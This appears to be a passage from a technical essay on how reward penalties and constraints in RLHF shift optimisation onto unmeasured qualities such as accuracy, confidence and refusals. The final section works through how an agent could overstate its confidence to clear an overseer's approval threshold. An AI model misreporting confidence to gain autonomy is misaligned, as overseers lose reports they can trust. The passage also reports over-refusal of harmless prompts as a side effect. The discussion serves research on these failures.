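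Even without a better proof, developers can measure whether the version they plan to release meets the cap. HC-RLHF's final test does this, and it doesn't depend on how that version was trained. If λ is still oscillating, developers can save several versions and choose one that meets the cap. This choice favours versions that happened to do well on the prompts used to compare them, so the final test needs prompts that weren't used in the comparison.

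## What happens to qualities that no constraint names

A model can pass a careful final test for safety and still get worse at something the test doesn't measure. Suppose, in the three-answer headache example, that B, the careful answer, gives the wrong temperature for a fever, while every factual claim in A and C is true. (C is dangerous because of its double dose, but it contains no false statement.) Accuracy is then 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. At η = 3, a safety floor of 0.85, which is equivalent to a weight of λ = 0.2 on safety, has this effect:

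| | Reference model | No floor | Safety floor of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.50 | 1.84 | 1.02 |
| Expected safety | 0.49 | −1.64 | 0.85 |
| Expected accuracy | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 2.6 | 0.60 |

The constraint replaces C with B, as the developer wanted. But B is the only inaccurate answer, and it now makes up 95% of the output. The developer would see a safe model with twice the reference model's usefulness score, but couldn't detect the loss of accuracy from either figure.

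The earlier covariance rule predicts this. As λ rises, the average of any other quality changes at η times its covariance with safety across the trained model's answers. With no floor, the covariance between accuracy and safety is −1.42, so raising λ from 0 to 0.01 lowers accuracy from 0.46 to 0.42. If the false claims had been in A and C instead of B, the same floor would have raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.95. A constraint can therefore help or harm a quality it doesn't name, depending on which answers replace the ones it discourages.

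The constrained model is also much closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.60 instead of 2.6, but this does not necessarily protect qualities that nobody is monitoring. When accuracy starts at 0.50, a divergence of 0.60 still allows it to fall by up to about 0.48, and in this case it fell by 0.45.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Reward models tend to overrate long answers, so developers often subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). This reinforcement-learning method samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward for each answer was

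reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting, starting from different random seeds, and tested them on new questions:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
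| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

TriviaQA consists of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 means the model's confidence gives no information about whether it is right.

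The models trained without a penalty did not decline on these measures, so preference training alone doesn't explain the decline. The penalty on long answers seems to have caused it. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, because correcting one flaw in the reward shifted the optimisation to another.

The evidence that TriviaQA accuracy fell is much stronger at λ = 8 than at λ = 4. At λ = 4, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from 0.47 to 0.57, so there may have been no loss. At λ = 8, it runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per model, an interval that wide suggests the four models differed a lot, and one or two bad runs may account for much of the average fall. The researchers used only one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts.

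Their explanation is that the models learn to drop hedges such as "I'm not certain, but". Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to answers that sound confident, and a length penalty adds to the incentive because hedges use up tokens. This could well explain the rise in stated confidence, but not the fall in accuracy, since removing a hedge doesn't make a right answer wrong. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at λ = 8, and lower accuracy accounted for about four fifths of that increase. The researchers didn't test whether the models had come to rely more on sounding confident. They also didn't measure whether the penalised models declined to answer more often, which would lower accuracy too, though they think this is unlikely.

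The reward model had other flaws to exploit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited it and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 suspicious features that a stronger model disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.

In the training experiment, the share of correct answers that models abandoned when a user challenged them showed no clear trend, at 0.58, 0.65 and 0.60. A rise in sycophancy might have been expected here too, because Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing a person's bad behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the prompt. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. By the covariance rule, a length penalty should then favour endorsement. But giving in to a challenge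 is a different kind of sycophancy from endorsing bad behaviour, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty of the same form to three larger models, and the answers still got worse late in training. The remaining fault was that the models were too cautious and refused requests they should have answered. Miao and colleagues gave examples of this but didn't compare refusal rates with those of the unpenalised models.

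### Whether a constraint would do the same

The length experiment used a fixed penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about constraints. In theory, a constraint has the same ideal solution as a fixed penalty with the right weight. If a fixed penalty brings the ideal model's average length down to 170 tokens, a cap of 170 tokens leads to the same model, with the same accuracy. A constraint therefore protects the qualities it leaves out no better than the equivalent penalty does.

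Real training may not get close to that solution. With the β of 0.02 that Lamparth and colleagues used, saving one token at λ = 8 would multiply an answer's odds under that solution by e⁴, or about 55. Their models shortened their answers by only a sixth, so training evidently stopped far from it, although the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. A multiplier that rose gradually from zero might take a different path to 170 tokens and end with a different accuracy.

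The length penalty also kept rewarding shorter answers however short they already were, whereas a length constraint stops favouring them once the model meets it. With a cap of 188 tokens, that would have happened near the λ = 4 result, where the loss of accuracy was small and uncertain. A moderate constraint may therefore do much less damage than a strong penalty, but a demanding one does not have this advantage.

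The side effects also depend on what the constraint limits. A length penalty discourages hedging, whereas a limit on harm would probably encourage hedging and refusals. I therefore think the experiment is good evidence that controlling one quality can damage another, but we can't use it to reliably predict which qualities a safety constraint would damage or by how much.

There seems to be little direct evidence from constrained training about qualities that no constraint names. Most of the results described earlier for Safe RLHF and its successors concern helpfulness and harm, the two qualities those methods train on. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists several of these successors, which change how training limits harm, or how strictly, but don't add a limit on anything else.

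The XSTest experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing a quality that no constraint names. The stricter constraint led to more refusals of harmless prompts, which neither constraint mentioned. But a refusal usually gets a low helpfulness score, so that score partly covered this quality. Accuracy on trivia questions would be a clearer example of an unnamed quality.

A direct test would be to train one group of models under a cap of 170 tokens and another with a fixed penalty that produces the same average length, then compare their TriviaQA accuracy. This should be affordable, because Lamparth and colleagues ran their training on a single rented GPU.

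### Why a fixed set of test answers can mislead

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, which Lamparth and colleagues call an audit distribution. They prove that no score based only on such a set can reliably show whether a bias has disappeared or moved. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

Their proof compares four reference models. Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and the developer removes length from it. Each feature follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in the reference model's answers, confidence is uncorrelated with quality, and β is 1. By the covariance rule, removing length changes each of the other features by the opposite of its correlation with length:

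| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The fix works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality rises, but so does overconfidence |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The published example has a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence where this table has −0.5, so confidence falls instead of rising. The proof works either way.)

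All four cases use the same test set, with the same original and corrected scores for its answers. Any score computed from the test set is therefore also the same, although quality rises in two cases and falls in the other two. The cases differ in how the features occur together in the reference model's own answers, and the test set contains no information about that. Adding more features or harder examples to the test set wouldn't help.

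Such tests may still be useful, even though the theorem shows that they can fail. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. These correlations are high enough to rule out a poor reward model, but not to show that a particular correction had no side effects.

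More encouragingly, Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester can distinguish the four cases by examining answers from two models, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The tester has to measure the change in true quality and in each of a panel of other qualities. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, since those changes define the four cases. Measuring true quality is the hard part. If the researchers had used MMLU to measure it in their own experiment, they would have found no loss.

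The negative result has one exception. If the test set consists of the reference model's own answers and the tester knows β, the tester can estimate the trained model's behaviour by reweighting those answers by exp(score/β). This is the forecast from the earlier headache example, and it fails in the same way when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives.

The researchers also tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, each used to choose the best of 64 answers. On a set of general instructions, one correction, by Huang and colleagues (2025), reduced the average correlation between score and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model, the within-prompt correlation changed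 from +0.07 to −0.14, so a mild bias towards long answers became a stronger bias towards short ones.

In a comparison that adjusted for length, the first correction made the chosen answers significantly worse for two of the five reward models and significantly better for two others. The second correction, which some of the same researchers had developed, made them better for four and worse for one. The effects were mostly small. Still, a developer who looked only at the overall correlation would have expected the first correction to work for all five.

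### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases. Five contained evidence that true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the best-of-64 experiment. Twelve reported better answers after the correction but didn't report changes across a stated list of other qualities. The other 13 either didn't measure the effect on true quality or didn't separate it from other changes. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model's answers were.

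By the researchers' standard, therefore, none of these works had shown that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. A correction can still work even if nobody has tested its side effects. A few of the works did measure other effects. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) counted refusals of harmless prompts and found that their method raised the rate by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. An increase that small would hardly matter to most users, so side effects aren't always serious.

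The review recommends testing each correction with at least two different reference models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the answers. It notes that a good result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel", because the optimisation may have shifted to a quality the panel does not measure. A panel that tracks only averages can also miss a change in which some answers improve and others get worse.

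A larger panel covers more qualities but also produces more false alarms. A developer who tests 20 unaffected qualities at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm. A stricter level would avoid most of them but miss more real losses. Such tests can also be uncertain, as with the λ = 4 models, whose results are consistent with both a slight gain in TriviaQA accuracy and a loss of nine percentage points.

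If the panel finds a loss, the developer can add a constraint on that quality. How much this lowers the expected score depends on what other answers the model can give. In the headache example, suppose the developer requires safety of at least 0.5 and accuracy of at least 0.46. With only A, B and C available, the expected score can't exceed 0.56, compared with 1.13 under the safety floor alone. But if the model can also write a version of B with the right temperature, the extra constraint can lead it to give that version, with no loss of usefulness or safety.

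*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses several faults at once by combining a correction for unreliable preference labels, a length penalty and a term that lowers the estimated reward of answers that are rare in the training data. The third doesn't require anyone to name a quality, and it would probably lower C's estimated reward. But it wouldn't protect against the error in B, because B is a common answer. The method's guarantee also applies to reward minus the length penalty, so it covers accuracy and confidence only if the reward already reflects them.

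### Adding calibration to the list

Stated confidence was among the qualities that changed under the length penalty, so calibration is an obvious candidate for its own constraint. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) note that Safe RLHF and several related methods include no training signal for calibration. They also prove that adding such a signal may not be enough if another part of the reward depends on the model's reported confidence.

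They consider an AI agent that proposes an action, reports its confidence r that the action will succeed, and can act alone only if an overseer approves. Let p be the true chance of success and q(r) the chance of approval. For an action worth 1 point if approved, the reward is

−w × (r − p)² + v × q(r)

where w is the weight on calibration and v is the weight on acting alone. The first term is highest when r equals p, so on its own it makes an accurate report the best one. If the chance of approval equals r, the best report becomes p + v/(2w). With w = 1 and v = 0.2, the agent should report 70% for an action with a 60% chance of success.

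A threshold can cause larger exaggerations. Suppose the overseer approves any action with a reported confidence of at least 80%. Reporting 80% then gains 0.2 and incurs a penalty of (0.8 − p)², so the net gain is positive whenever p is above about 0.35. The overseer would see the same 80% for an action with a 40% chance of success and one with a 75% chance.

The trilemma is that an agent can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous all at once if some tasks are too hard for it to do reliably. It can achieve any two. For example, an agent that asks for permission when it is unsure can be helpful and calibrated, and one that attempts only safe actions can be calibrated and autonomous. The theorem rules out only perfection on all three, so good compromises are still possible.

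Lovén and colleagues report that an experiment with 540 configurations confirmed all five of their predictions, and that the results held for two more model families. The experiment used best-of-N selection instead of training, and they caution that one of their estimators exaggerates the largest effects.

A constraint on calibration would limit the exaggeration without removing it. Suppose the average of (r − p)² can't exceed 0.01. If approval rises in proportion to r, the agent can still overstate its confidence by 0.1 every time. With the 80% threshold, it can report 80% on one task in nine when the action has a 50% chance of success, provided its other reports are accurate. Small exaggerations are also hard to detect, because halving an exaggeration quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it. For actions that succeed about 60% of the time, it takes roughly 100 outcomes to detect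 an exaggeration of 0.1 and about 600 to detect one of 0.04.

The same conflict can arise without an overseer. Lamparth and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues' (2025) finding that reward models score otherwise identical answers higher when the answers state higher confidence. If a preference score rises by 0.2 as stated confidence goes from 0 to 1, and the weight on calibration is 1, the formula again gives an exaggeration of 0.1. A larger calibration weight would shrink this error, but it would disappear only if the preference score stopped rewarding confidence for its own sake.
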